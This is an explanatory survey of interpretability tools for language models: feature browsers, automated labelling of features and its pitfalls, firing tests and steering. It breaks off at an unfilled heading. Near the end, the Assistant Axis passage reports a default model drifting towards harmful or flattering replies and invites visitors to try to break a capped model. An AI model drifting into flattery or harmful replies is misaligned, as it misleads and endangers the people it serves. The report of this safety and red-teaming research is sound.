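*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues at Google, 2021) is a well-known demonstration of how top examples can mislead. The researchers ran about 625,000 sentences from four collections through BERT, an earlier language model. They took the vector that its last layer produces for each whole sentence and ranked the sentences by their value on one neuron at a time.

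The questions from Quora that most strongly activated neuron 221 all asked about the meaning of songs. In a set of Wikipedia passages, the top sentences were about historical events and began with dates. In novels, they described people pulling documents, business cards and walkie-talkies out of bags and pockets. Any one of these lists would have justified a confident label for the neuron, but the three labels would have had nothing in common.

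To find out how common this was, two people looked at sets of ten sentences and marked any pattern they saw. They knew which collection a set came from, but not whether its sentences were top examples or a random selection. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets of top examples and in only 14% of the random sets, so the patterns in the top examples were real. But neurons averaged 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections, so the pattern depended on the text.

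Random directions did just as well as neurons, with a pattern in 82% of their sets. This is a bigger problem for feature pages than the changing labels. BERT places sentences with similar meanings close together, so the sentences furthest along *any* direction tend to resemble one another. A reader can therefore find a clear theme in the top examples of a direction the model makes no particular use of. Bolukbasi and colleagues also point out that each collection covers only a narrow slice of possible English sentences. The four collections were different enough that a simple classifier could tell them apart using BERT's vectors.

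"An Interpretability Illusion for BERT" distinguishes concepts that match a direction in the model's activation space across all text from concepts that match it only among sentences like those in one dataset. The paper tests whether a given word becomes steadily more or less common as a neuron's value rises. Within a single collection of text, this was true for 23% to 30% of the neuron-word pairs tested, but only 7.4% of pairs showed the pattern in both a collection of novels and a collection of Wikipedia passages. The paper recommends testing every interpretation on several datasets.

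Unlike a BERT neuron, an SAE feature is trained to be inactive on most text. It should therefore be less prone to this kind of illusion than a random direction, which has some value on every sentence. The recommendation still applies, because a page that uses one text collection can't show what a feature does on another.

*Announcing Neuronpedia* says that "maximum activating examples can be misleading" and gives this as the reason for letting visitors test features on new text. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* reports that earlier work found a component can have different functions on different parts of the input distribution. Both observations support the concern that feature pages can mislead readers, but they don't establish how often the pages for SAE features do.

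### What the published browsers contain

Browsers differ in how much of a model they cover and what text they use. Neuroscope, which Neel Nanda released in 2022, covers the neurons of 25 small language models and has no SAE features. For each neuron, it shows the twenty 1,024-token sequences that activate it most strongly. Neuroscope uses much more text than most later browsers, and Nanda chose the text to match each model's training data. He ran some models on nine billion tokens of OpenWebText (a collection of web pages), others on two billion tokens of the Pile (a large public collection of books, code, websites and other text), and the rest on a mixture of web text and Python code.

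*DeepDecipher* (Garde, Kran and Barez, 2023) shows Neuroscope's examples for the same models, along with GPT-4's labels for the neurons of two GPT-2 models. It also shows graphs of which tokens a neuron needs, made by replacing tokens in its strongest examples one by one. Readers can use these graphs to search for neurons. In one small model, Garde and colleagues found seven neurons for "hello" and none for the Spanish "hola", which is consistent with its training text having been filtered for English. Of eight neurons for "apple", five responded to the company, two to the fruit, and one was ambiguous. All this information comes from each neuron's strongest examples, so the search could miss a neuron that responds only moderately to "hola". Garde and colleagues also warn that these examples may not represent a neuron's usual behaviour.

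Most later feature pages followed the design of Anthropic's browser for *Towards Monosemanticity*. The browser has a page for every feature, a view of 25 texts that shows all the features active on each token, and a map that places similar features from two dictionaries close together. The view by text helps with sampling bias because it shows features wherever they fire, weakly or strongly. But most rare features won't appear in only 25 texts.

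Anthropic and OpenAI could show only part of what they found in larger closed models. Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet and published a selection to browse. In June 2024 OpenAI announced 16 million features from GPT-4, but Willison (2024) noted in *Extracting Concepts from GPT-4* that the viewer had only 65,536, about 0.4% of them. The viewer showed activations on a version of the Pile without its copyrighted parts, instead of on OpenAI's training data. This version lacks several collections of books and subtitles, so the page for a feature that responds to dialogue in novels might be missing its strongest examples.

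In that viewer, Willison came across feature 5140, which seemed to combine God's approval, telling a doctor about prescriptions and information passed to the Admiralty. The feature may mix unrelated things or stand for something broader, such as dealing with an authority. Outsiders couldn't test it on their own sentences to find out, because GPT-4 is a closed model.

| Browser | Model | What is on show | Text |
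|---|---|---|---|
| Neuroscope | 25 small models | Neurons, 20 sequences each | Chosen to match training data |
| DeepDecipher, by Garde and colleagues | The same 25 | Neuroscope's examples, plus labels for two models and graphs for one | As for Neuroscope |
| *Towards Monosemanticity*, by Bricken and colleagues | One-layer model | All features of 90 dictionaries, with 512 to 131,072 each | The Pile |
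| *Scaling Monosemanticity*, by Templeton and colleagues | Claude 3 Sonnet | A selection from about 1, 4 and 34 million | Similar to part of the pretraining data |
| OpenAI's viewer | GPT-4 | 65,536 of 16 million | The Pile without copyrighted parts |
| Gemma Scope on Neuronpedia | Gemma 2 | Part of more than 30 million | The Pile without copyrighted parts |
| Gemma Scope 2 on Neuronpedia | Gemma 3 | More than 64 million of several hundred million | The Pile without copyrighted parts, or chats |

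Even for open-weight models, making every page is a large job. Decode Research had made about 20% of its planned pages for the first Gemma Scope when it asked for money to finish them, according to Manifund's *Decode Research compute for generating dashboards*. Gemma Scope 2 is much larger. McDougall and colleagues trained SAEs in two sizes and at two sparsity levels for each of three locations in every layer of Gemma 3 27B, for a total of about 1.7 million features per layer. That makes at least 90 million features across the model's more than 50 layers, and the chat version has as many again. The 64 million features with pages in January 2026 are therefore a minority of those trained. Anyone can download the SAEs and make the missing pages with the same software.

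Neuronpedia has become the main public collection of such pages. By autumn 2026 it listed 40 models, up from 11 in March 2025, and advertised more than five terabytes of activations, labels and other data. The models range from GPT-2 Small to DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The dictionaries come from companies such as Google DeepMind, Alibaba and OpenAI, university groups such as OpenMOSS at Fudan University, and individual researchers.

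A feature can have a page without being open to live tests. When Neuronpedia first listed Google's SAEs for Gemma 3 1B in late 2025, search on visitors' own text was switched off for that model, according to Neuronpedia's *Gemma-3-1B*.

### When the text does not suit the model

Feature pages for two versions of the same model can draw their examples from different text. The drift page uses chat conversations because it belongs to the chat version of Gemma 3 27B. For the base version of Gemma 3 1B, which hasn't had chat training, Neuronpedia used 392,802 prompts of 256 tokens from the Pile without its copyrighted parts. McDougall and colleagues started each chat SAE from the matching base SAE and trained it further on Gemma's replies to chat prompts, so it is natural to compare features with the same number. NP-Feature-Compare, a tool by Melissa Wessel, shows two features side by side for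 this purpose. But if one page uses chats and the other the Pile, a difference between their examples may come from the text rather than the model.

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, a 2025 OpenAI paper, describes language models trained only on Python code, with most of their weights forced to zero during training. The aim is a model simple enough that people can trace how it performs a task, instead of taking an ordinary one apart with an SAE. The paper reports that the smallest set of parts able to do a simple task was about 16 times smaller in such a model than in an ordinary one with a similar error. Disabling those few parts while leaving the rest intact severely damaged the model's performance on the task.

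Lin and colleagues worked with OpenAI to put the Python model on Neuronpedia in 2026. The top activations on their first pages made no sense. The existing Python datasets contained comments, variable names and strings with words that were not in the model's training data, and these filled the lists. The team removed or replaced the unfamiliar strings in an existing dataset and generated the pages again. The new pages were easier to interpret, although the model had not changed.

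This was a sensible correction, since the model had never learned to handle the unfamiliar words and its reaction to them is little evidence of what it does learn. But a reader of the new pages can't see how the neurons behave on ordinary Python with comments, which is what most people would give a coding model. Both versions of the pages are valid, but they show the neurons on different data, and a reader has to check the dataset's name to know which.

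The Python model also needed a new layout because its neurons carry meaning in both directions. The pages put the strongest positive and negative activations side by side. For one neuron, the top positive examples are the keyword `for` and the top negative examples are the built-in function `sorted`. A page that ranked only the highest activations would look complete but leave out the `sorted` examples.

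The visualiser draws the connections around a chosen neuron. Vertical lines stand for channels of the residual stream, and the reader can see which channels feed the neuron, which it writes to and which other neurons use them. The diagram is readable only because so few weights are left. The visualiser covers neurons but not attention. Lin and colleagues warned that they had not fully validated the release and advised caution in using it for research.

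Arnau Marin-Llobet and Stefan Heimersheim applied a stricter test to the same model on Weightpedia, their site with pages for single weights. They set a weight to zero, measure how much the model's predictions change across many pieces of text, and look at examples from several bands of effect size instead of only the largest. They aim for a description precise enough to write as a short program that predicts when the weight matters. A vague label such as "loops" would fail this test because it doesn't specify which tokens count.

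*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), which grew out of this project, reports that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in weight-sparse models pass its checks for having their own explanation. The same isn't true of ordinary dense models, with Pythia-70M as the control. The researchers looked for explanations that hold across the whole training distribution, because a weight can take part in many circuits and contribute differently to each.

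## Where the labels on features come from and how reliable they are

Nobody can read tens of millions of feature pages, so readers usually find features by searching their labels. A feature with a wrong label is hard to find, and a reader who does find it starts with the wrong idea of what it represents. Lin reported more than 50 million labels on Neuronpedia in March 2025. Language models must have written nearly all of them, because players of the site's early game had contributed only about 10,000.

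### OpenAI's method of 2023

The usual recipe comes from OpenAI's paper *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, in which Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) labelled all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2. *Automated Interpretability*, a set of course notes by Atkinson and Feucht (2024), describes the procedure. For each neuron, it goes like this:

1. Run GPT-2 XL on tens of thousands of short text excerpts and record the neuron's activation on every token.
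2. Show GPT-4 some of the excerpts with the strongest activations, as a list of tokens with a number beside each, and ask for a short description of what the neuron responds to.
3. Give GPT-4 only this description and a set of excerpts without the numbers. Ask it to predict the neuron's activation on each token. In this role GPT-4 is called the simulator.
4. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and the true activations. This is the label's score.

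The correlation is 1 if the predictions rise and fall in exact proportion to the true activations, and 0 if the two have no linear relation. Scoring uses both the excerpts that activate the neuron most strongly and random ones, because most neurons fire so rarely that random text alone may contain hardly any activations to predict.

A label can be wrong and still score well. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group that published a study of labelling methods in July 2024, gives the example of a feature that fires on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". Suppose its label is just "the word stop", and the feature fires equally strongly on ten of the 200 tokens in the scoring texts. If every "stop" follows "don't" or "won't", the label scores a perfect 1. If the 200 tokens also include ten cases of "stop" after other words, half of the label's positive predictions are wrong, but the score falls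 only to 0.69.

OpenAI reported that the vast majority of GPT-4's labels scored poorly even on this lenient test. Over 1,000 neurons had a label scoring at least 0.8, but it called most of these neurons "not very interesting". Scores were lower for later layers and larger models. People wrote better labels than GPT-4, although GPT-4 could improve its own by thinking of possible counterexamples and revising the label based on how the neuron responded.

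Poor labels are partly due to the neurons themselves, because a short description can't fit a neuron with five unrelated meanings. Bills and colleagues also searched for directions that are easier to describe. They wrote a label for a direction, adjusted the direction to fit the label better, and repeated these steps. Atkinson and Feucht report that the directions found this way in layer 10 scored 0.718 on average, against 0.147 for the layer's neurons. The comparison favours the directions because the search optimised them for the score.

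Bills and colleagues also had a stricter score that involves intervening in the model. They ran GPT-2 XL with the simulator's predictions in place of the neuron's true activations and measured how much its next-token probabilities changed:

```
score = 1 − D(simulated) / D(mean)
```

*D(simulated)* is the average change in the output when the predicted activations replace the real ones, and *D(mean)* is the average change when the neuron is fixed at its average value. If these are 0.02 and 0.10, the label scores 1 − 0.02/0.10 = 0.8. A label that does no better than the average scores 0. This score takes a lot of computation, so the paper mostly used the correlation between predicted and real activations, which it found to be a reasonable substitute. It also checked that people preferred the labels with higher scores, in case GPT-4's labels contained hints that only GPT-4 could use.

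OpenAI released a viewer for the labels and published the underlying data. According to its documentation, the data for each neuron include the excerpts that activate it most strongly and random samples from several ranges of activation, so readers can also check a label against weaker activations.

### The Neuronpedia game

Commenters on *New OpenAI paper*, a LessWrong forum post, suggested making neuron labelling a crowdsourced game, with GPT-4 checking the answers. Lin built Neuronpedia as a reference site using OpenAI's data and code, with informal advice from William Saunders, one of the paper's authors. In an early experiment, Lin turned the site into a game of this kind. He wanted to collect human labels, have language models score them, and use the results to train models that could explain neurons accurately. Players submitted more than 10,000 labels, and half scored higher than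 GPT-4's.

This is weaker evidence for the players than it may seem, because players would also win about half the time if they and GPT-4 were equally good and chance decided each comparison.

The scoring also depended on GPT-4. Neuronpedia's scoring program used it to predict the activations on 20 texts of 64 tokens each and compared the predictions with the true values, as OpenAI had done. The highest-scoring label was therefore the one that most helped GPT-4 predict the activations on those 1,280 tokens. A vague label could score higher than a precise one that GPT-4 misinterpreted, and the score didn't test whether either label was accurate on other text.

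In a comment on Neuronpedia, one player described a neuron that seemed to respond to sport. The player then noticed that all its example texts contained numbers, including a weaker one about ozone levels in Los Angeles, and wondered whether it responded to "words around numbers" and fired on sport because sports reports are full of them. The player decided that it was probably a sports neuron after all. If nearly all the scoring texts are sports reports containing numbers, the two labels will get similar scores.

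Lin ended the game because it served only one part of one research question.

### Other ways to score a label

EleutherAI treats a label as a classifier that sorts text into passages where the feature fires and passages where it doesn't. A label that is too broad has high recall, because it covers most of the text on which the feature fires, but low precision, because it also covers text on which the feature is silent. "The word stop" is an example. A label that mentions only "don't" has the opposite fault, because it misses every "stop" after "won't". EleutherAI considers OpenAI's score biased towards recall, and tested several cheaper alternatives:

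- **Detection** shows a language model whole passages and asks which of them activate the feature, given its label. The test uses fifty passages on which the feature fires, spread evenly from its weakest activations to its strongest, and twenty random ones on which it doesn't.
- **Fuzzing** uses passages on which the feature fires and highlights some tokens in each. The model has to say whether the highlights are on the right tokens. In fifty passages they are, and in twenty they are on tokens where the feature is silent.
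- **Generation** asks a model to write ten passages that fit the label and counts how many of them activate the feature.

EleutherAI scores detection and fuzzing by balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two kinds of passage. A model that always answered "yes" would be right on 50 of 70 passages, or 71%, but its balanced accuracy would be 50%. The average of the detection and fuzzing scores correlated at 0.61 with OpenAI's score, so the methods broadly agree but would rank many labels differently.

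These alternatives have weaknesses too. Random passages seldom contain the word "stop", so they rarely reveal that a label is too broad. EleutherAI suggests using passages that activate similar features as harder counterexamples, but its method for this was unfinished. In fuzzing, the model mostly failed to spot misplaced highlights. Generation was more revealing, because a significant fraction of the labels led to passages that didn't activate the feature at all.

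Labels written from only the strongest examples scored lower than labels written from examples across the whole range.

Neuronpedia's variant also shows the labelling model the output tokens that the feature promotes. In EleutherAI's tests, this kind of information didn't improve scores significantly overall, but it was essential for some features. One feature in Pythia, a small open-weight model, fired on assorted punctuation and function words, and the labelling model couldn't find a pattern in them. The feature promoted "her", "she", "herself" and similar words, so the labelling model relabelled it as promoting feminine pronouns.

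Detection is the wrong test for that label because the label describes the feature's effect, not the text that triggers it. To test it, a researcher has to change the feature's activation and see whether "she" becomes more or less likely. A label can also describe what triggers a feature but leave out its effect. In OpenAI's example, a neuron that fires on full stops might make the model start the next word with a capital letter, or it might be counting sentences. The label "full stops" would score equally well in both cases.

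### What labels cost

EleutherAI estimated the cost of labelling 1.5 million GPT-2 features at July 2024 prices. The table's last column scales those estimates to the 50 million labels that Neuronpedia reported in March 2025.

| Method | 1.5 million features | 50 million labels |
|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI's method with Llama 3.1 | $1,300 | about $43,000 |
| EleutherAI's method with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $8,500 | about $283,000 |
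| Earlier methods | about $200,000 | about $6.7 million |

The last column shows that the choice of method affects cost more than the choice of model does. Its figures aren't what Neuronpedia paid, since Neuronpedia's labels come from several models and methods, and prices have changed since 2024.

Most of the saving comes from scoring. To score a label on five examples, OpenAI's simulation method needs a prompt of about 24,000 tokens, while detection or fuzzing needs fewer than 800. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, writing a million labels would have cost $3,400. Scoring them would have cost another $2,540 with detection or fuzzing, or $96,000 with simulation. According to Neuronpedia's documentation for the game's scoring program, one score with GPT-4 cost 30 cents. At that price, scoring 50 million labels would cost $15 million.

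Cost probably helps explain why some labels on Neuronpedia have no score. The first neuron of GPT-2 Small has two unscored labels there that have little in common. GPT-4 Turbo's is "words that indicate personal names or locations", while GPT-5's describes mentions of a particular basketball player and runs of repeated numerals. For neuron 2771 in the same layer, the explaining model's output was that no specific pattern activates "Neuron 4", and the site stored this as an unscored label.

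Features from SAEs can have conflicting labels too. Neuronpedia's *oai_token-act-pair* page, which lists recent labels made with OpenAI's method, includes three for one feature of Google's Gemma 2B. GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo both described place names, but GPT-4o mini described economic agreements and negotiations. Someone searching for features about trade talks would find this one because of GPT-4o mini's label alone. For another feature, in GPT-2 Small, Neuronpedia lists almost the same label from three models, about the word "explain" and explanations.

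### Tests of accuracy

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested 300 of OpenAI's labels, picked at random from the roughly 1,700 that scored at least 0.8, the top 0.6%. For each label, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit it and put each into a sentence. The researchers also searched a large body of text for passages on which the neuron fired, and GPT-3.5 judged whether these fit the label. The researchers checked the test sentences by hand and found more than 95% valid.

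In a test of 300 neurons labelled by GPT-4, the neurons fired on 64% of the sentences that fit their labels, and only 50% of the sentences on which they fired fit the label. One neuron labelled "days of the week" responded to "Wednesday" but not to "Thursday", and also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia. GPT-4's labels did contain some information, since labels assigned to neurons at random matched nothing. But among these 300 neurons, labels with higher GPT-4 scores weren't more accurate (the correlation was −0.1).

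Huang and colleagues explain how a label can be half wrong and still have a perfect score. For example, a neuron that fires only on "2000" might be labeled "years 2000 and 2001". GPT-4's score used ten excerpts, five with the strongest activations and five random ones. The strongest all contain "2000", so only a random excerpt containing "2001" could expose the mistake. If one excerpt in a thousand contains "2001", the chance that at least one of the five random excerpts does is about 0.5%.

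Their test is stricter than OpenAI's claim. They counted any activation above zero as firing, while OpenAI said only that a score of 0.8 means a label accounts for most of a neuron's strongest behaviour. A label could describe strong activations well and still fail on weak ones. Even then, the label "days of the week" could mislead a reader who takes it to mean that the neuron responds to Thursday.

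Huang and colleagues then tested whether GPT-2 XL uses neurons for the concepts in their labels. In one task, the model completes "The year after 2023 is". The researchers replace the activation of a neuron labelled "years" with its value on "The year after 2000 is". If the neuron carries the year, the model should now answer 2001. They ran these tests on groups of neurons whose labels mentioned numbers, verbs, times or places. On most tasks, changing the neurons picked out by GPT-4's labels had about the same effect as changing random neurons. Neurons labelled for numbers did better than random ones, but far worse than neurons the researchers chose by measuring which ones fired on the right words.

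Huang and colleagues never found a task in which changing one neuron changed the answer as predicted, so the failure is partly due to using single neurons as the unit. The labels are also vague. More than 30% of OpenAI's labels contain the phrase "related to", and a label such as "mentions of pizza and related food items" leaves it unclear whether pasta, mozzarella or both are included. Huang and colleagues suggest writing explanations in something stricter, such as a programming language.

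These figures are for GPT-4's labels on neurons in a model from 2019, so they don't give an error rate for newer labels on SAE features. *Beyond Top Activations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) evaluates how well labels fit neurons in image models across all inputs. It covers 100 neurons from each of two image classifiers, with five automatic methods labeling each neuron, for a total of 1,000 neuron-label pairs. Crowd workers saw a label with 15 photographs at a time and picked the photographs that showed the concept. The researchers used these answers to estimate how closely the presence of the concept followed the neuron's activation.

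Having workers check all 50,000 photographs for one pair of feature and label would have cost about $600, so Oikarinen and colleagues used SigLIP, a model that matches images with text, to choose photographs that were likely to be informative. They corrected for this choice by weighting the answers, so that a photograph ten times as likely to be picked counted a tenth as much.

The study also allowed for workers' mistakes, because they gave wrong answers about 23% of the time in a trial with known answers. If a concept appears in 5% of photographs and all three workers report seeing it in one, the probability that it is there is only 66%. If two of the three report it, the probability is 15%, although a majority vote would count the concept as present. The study used 180 photographs per pair and three workers per photograph, and cost $2,160 instead of about $90,000.

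The best method, Linear Explanations, had an average correlation of only 0.21. It chooses the concept that best fits the neuron's whole range of activations. MAIA and DnD, the two methods that use large language models to write labels, scored 0.11 and 0.10. Oikarinen and colleagues think these two did badly because they use only the inputs that activate the neuron most strongly, which makes their labels too specific, and because their labels vary a lot in quality.

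Linear Explanations had an advantage, though, because it uses SigLIP to find its concepts and the researchers also used SigLIP's guesses to interpret the workers' answers. When they left those guesses out, its average score fell to about 0.11 and its lead over the simpler method CLIP-Dissect was no longer statistically significant, according to the supplement by Oikarinen and colleagues. Scores were still low, and the language-model methods still did poorly. It is uncertain whether these results carry over to feature pages for language models. Oikarinen and colleagues expect language models to do better at labelling SAE features, because the strongest examples are a better guide to those features.

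### When one label is not enough

A neuron with several meanings needs several labels. In *NeuronScope*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) have GPT-4o draft broad descriptions of a neuron, split them into single conditions and group similar conditions. GPT-4o then rewrites each group's label up to five times, keeping the versions that best predict activations. They tested the 200 neurons that fired most often in each of four layers and found an average of 4.5 to 5.5 meanings per neuron in Llama 3.1 8B and 2.2 to 2.5 in Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 4B.

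The rewriting raised scores by about 0.05 to 0.10 over the same method without it, to between 0.39 and 0.66. The paper compares its labels with those of an existing method only through side-by-side examples, so it doesn't establish how much several labels improve on one.

The counts may also be too high, because the method groups descriptions and can count one meaning twice if it is described in two ways. For a Llama neuron that responds to American university towns, the method counted three meanings: the token "Rolla" (a town in Missouri), towns known for an institution, and the names of any towns in the world. The third includes the other two. Real meanings can also get lost. The first drafts of another neuron's labels mentioned words such as "Calculate" and "Compute", but none of its six final labels did. The neurons that fire most often are also not typical.

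### Before relying on a label

A label is good enough for choosing which pages to open. Before using one as evidence, a reader can do the following:

1. Check which model wrote the label, with which method, and whether it has a score. A score is informative only if the reader knows what kind it is, since a high correlation on ten or twenty texts can hide a label that is far too broad.
2. Read the example passages before looking at the label, write a description, and compare the two. If the page has weaker activations, read those as well.
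3. Compare the label with the output tokens the feature promotes. If the label describes what the feature *does*, these tokens are more relevant than the passages.
4. Ask a different model for a second label, which Neuronpedia lets visitors do from the feature's page. Disagreement is a clear warning. Agreement is weaker evidence, because both models may have seen the same few passages.
5. Rewrite the label as a prediction that could fail, for example "fires on every day of the week, and on nothing else". If the host runs the model, test it on sentences that fit the label and on near misses.

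A search that finds nothing can also mislead. The model may have the feature, but its label may use other words or be wrong, or the site may have no page for it. Readers can try synonyms and, where the site allows it, search with a sentence that should activate the feature.

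## Testing a feature on new text, and steering with it

On a live feature page, a reader can test a feature's label on new sentences. The server runs the model on each sentence up to the feature's layer and returns the feature's activation at each token. The reader can compare these activations with the strongest ones in the stored examples.

### Trying to break the label "red"

After OpenAI released SAEs for GPT-2 Small, Lin loaded about 325,000 of their features into Neuronpedia and looked for one that represented the colour red. A search for "red" found a feature that fired most strongly inside the word "Credentials". It responded to the letters "red" wherever they appeared, and to the colour only about 35% of the time.

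He searched again with "My favorite color is red." and sorted the results by their activation on "red". The top feature had the automatic label "the color adjective 'red'". Its strongest examples included "red jumpsuit", but it also fired on "rediscovered" and "redraw". The next result, feature 22004 in layer 1, looked much better because all its top examples used "red" as a separate colour word, as in "red fruit" and "red door".

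These examples fit the label "the colour red", but they fit "the word 'red'" equally well. To tell the two apart, Lin copied one into the test box and changed "red" to "crimson". The feature fired much more weakly, but "crimson" was still the token with the highest activation. The feature also fired on "My favorite color is crimson."

This rules out "the word 'red'" as a complete description. To narrow the label down further, a reader could write sentences on which the remaining candidates disagree:

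| Test sentence | "The word 'red'" | "The colour red" | "Colours in general" |
|---|---|---|---|
| She painted the door crimson. | Silent | Fires | Fires |
| She painted the door blue. | Silent | Silent | Fires |
| The permit got lost in red tape. | Fires | Silent | Silent |

The passage Lin edited mentioned many other colours, but the feature still responded most strongly to "crimson". This is some evidence against the explanation "colours in general", since a feature with that meaning should respond about as strongly to the others.

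A feature can respond to words that its stored examples give readers no reason to suspect. For one feature in layer 3, all twenty top examples were the word "love", and GPT-4 had labelled it accordingly. When Lin replaced "love" with "like", the feature did not activate, but when he replaced it with "hate", it did.

A firing test gives evidence about which texts activate a feature. If the reader changes only one word, the test also shows whether that word affects the activation. It can't show that the model uses the feature. GPT-2 Small, for example, could compute a "red" feature on every mention of the colour even if its later layers didn't use it.

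### Searching with a text

Neuronpedia can search for the features that respond most strongly to a text. The search doesn't use labels, so it can find features whose labels are wrong or missing.

Lin tried it on a passage about the *Odyssey*. For each of the top 25 features, he checked whether the word that activated it most in the passage was also the word that activated it most in its stored examples. All 25 matched, counting "insight" and "insights" as the same word, compared with four of the top 25 neurons. Of the 25 features, 22 came from layer 0. Features from later layers did worse, and Lin couldn't explain why. This may be partly because his criterion favors features that track single words.

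Features for the context that a reader adds also take up places in the list. In the search for "My favorite color is red.", three of the first four results were about "favorite", "color" and "My". A large dictionary can also add irrelevant results. If each of 325,000 features had a 1 in 10,000 chance of firing on a given token for some irrelevant reason, about 32 would do so. A reader should therefore test a feature on text other than the text used to find it.

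### Steering and its controls

Steering tests whether a feature affects the output. The host changes the activation while the model runs:

```
h' = h + α d
```

Here *h* is the activation at the feature's layer, *d* is the feature's direction and α is the strength. The later layers use *h'* instead of *h*. If adding a "red" direction makes the model write about red things, the direction has a causal effect on the output. Testing which text makes the feature fire cannot show this.

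A large α can damage the output whatever the feature means. Adding the direction (0.6, 0.8) to the earlier activation (3, 4) with α = 1 gives (3.6, 4.8), a modest change. With α = 10, the result is (9, 12), three times as long as the original. The later layers may never have received such a vector during training, and the text can become repetitive or incoherent.

Neuronpedia lets visitors steer with a feature or with a vector of their own. They can set the strength, the temperature (how random the choice of words is) and the seed, which fixes the random choices so that a run can be repeated. These settings are enough for several controls:

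- Run the same prompt and seed with α = 0. The model may mention the concept anyway.
- Add a random direction of the same length. If the output changes as much, the change says little about the feature.
- Steer with an unrelated feature at the same strength. Real features may disturb the model more than random directions do.
- Try several strengths, including negative ones. An effect that grows with α and reverses with its sign is better evidence than one that appears only when the text is falling apart.
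- Use several prompts and count the results. It is easy to remember the one striking output.

A well-controlled steering result shows only what happens when a researcher adds the feature's direction, *d*. If *d* points towards the output vector for "red", adding enough of it will make the model write "red", whether or not the model relies on the feature in ordinary text. To test whether it does, they can subtract the feature's contribution, *f d*, where the feature fires naturally, and see whether the model's predictions change. If the predictions don't change, another feature may be carrying the same information. Interfaces for attribution graphs apply such interventions to several features along a traced path.

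### How SAE steering compares with simple methods

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering methods on the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. It took 500 concepts per layer, for two layers of each model, from Neuronpedia's labels for Gemma Scope. Each steered model answered ten ordinary instructions per concept, and a language model rated the answers from 0 to 2 on whether they contained the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently.

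The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so an answer rated 2, 2 and 0 scores 0, whereas its ordinary average would be 1.33. This penalises a method that adds the concept but ruins the text. Wu and colleagues tried 14 steering strengths per concept, chose the best on half of the instructions and scored it on the other half. For SAE features, they scaled each strength by the feature's highest activation on Neuronpedia.

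They also tested how well each method detects a concept in text. They report the AUROC, which is the probability that a text with the concept scores higher than one without it (0.5 for guessing).

| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of further training | 0.615 | Not tested |
| ReFT-r1, Wu and colleagues' own method | 0.543 | 0.938 |
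| Difference in means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE feature chosen by its label | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |

Difference in means averages the activations on texts that contain the concept, subtracts the average for texts that don't, and uses the result as the direction. It needs only a few dozen examples of each kind of text, and it beat the SAEs on both tasks. With every method, the model followed its instructions less well as the steering got stronger.

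Wu and colleagues attribute part of the SAEs' poor results to Neuronpedia's labels, which tend to describe single words and miss broader concepts. The last two rows support this explanation for detection. Using labelled examples to choose features from the same dictionaries raised the AUROC from 0.695 to 0.917. It didn't improve steering, so a feature that fires on the right texts can still steer the output poorly. The 2B model's SAEs were also at a disadvantage because they came from the version without chat training, but the SAEs did about as badly on the 9B model.

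In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) offer what they call a partial rebuttal. They found that SAEs come close to LoRA's score on AxBench when a supervised procedure selects and labels the features. Even with only its interpretability-based components, they found, the procedure picks features that cause what their labels describe to a surprising degree. This suggests that the choice of features was a large part of the problem. But LoRA itself scored well below prompting in the original comparison, and SAEs are less appealing if steering well with them requires supervision.

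For someone who only wants Gemma to write about bridges, prompting works better than steering. AxBench also matters to readers of feature pages because, if they steer with a feature chosen by its label and nothing relevant happens, the problem could be the label, the feature or the steering strength.

### Golden Gate Claude and the Assistant Axis

In May 2024, Anthropic let the public talk to a steered version of Claude 3 Sonnet, a closed model, with a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge strengthened. Users could switch to it by clicking a bridge icon in the Claude interface. When Willison asked it for names for a pet pelican, its first suggestion was "Golden Gate". Its recipe for chocolate-covered pretzels included pouring the chocolate "over the bridge/brick combination". The steered model was available for about 24 hours.

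In their paper on Claude 3 Sonnet, according to Wu and colleagues, Templeton and colleagues steered by clamping, which sets a feature to a fixed value *c* instead of adding a fixed amount:

```
h' = h + (c − f) d
```

Clamping changes little if the feature's activation *f* is already close to *c*. If the feature is inactive, clamping changes its activation by the full *c*. Clamping to a high value therefore introduces the concept even on unrelated prompts, such as a question about pretzels.

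Golden Gate Claude was stronger evidence than a page of selected outputs, because people Anthropic hadn't chosen could test it with their own prompts. They could also ask the ordinary Claude the same question. But they couldn't change the steering strength, choose another feature or try a random direction, so they couldn't tell how unusual this feature was. The pretzel recipe, which nobody could follow, also shows that strong steering can make answers useless.

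The Assistant Axis demonstration, which Chanin and colleagues announced in January 2026, gives readers more control because it uses an open-weight model, Llama 70B. The axis is a direction meant to track how far the model is from its usual assistant persona. "Activation capping" limits how far the activation can drift along that direction. The site shows the default and capped models side by side. In its prepared conversations, the default model drifts towards harmful or flattering replies. Visitors can also write their own conversations and share the results.

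Chanin and colleagues invite visitors to try to break the capped model and say that it is "not unbreakable". One successful attempt would disprove a claim that capping always works, but a run of failures is much weaker evidence that it does. Even if the true success rate were 14%, a reader who made 20 attempts would fail every time in about one case in twenty. That calculation assumes random attempts, which a skilled attacker's wouldn't be. Comparing the capped model with the default model is a useful control, but it doesn't show whether capping a different direction would have worked too.

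### Natural language autoencoders

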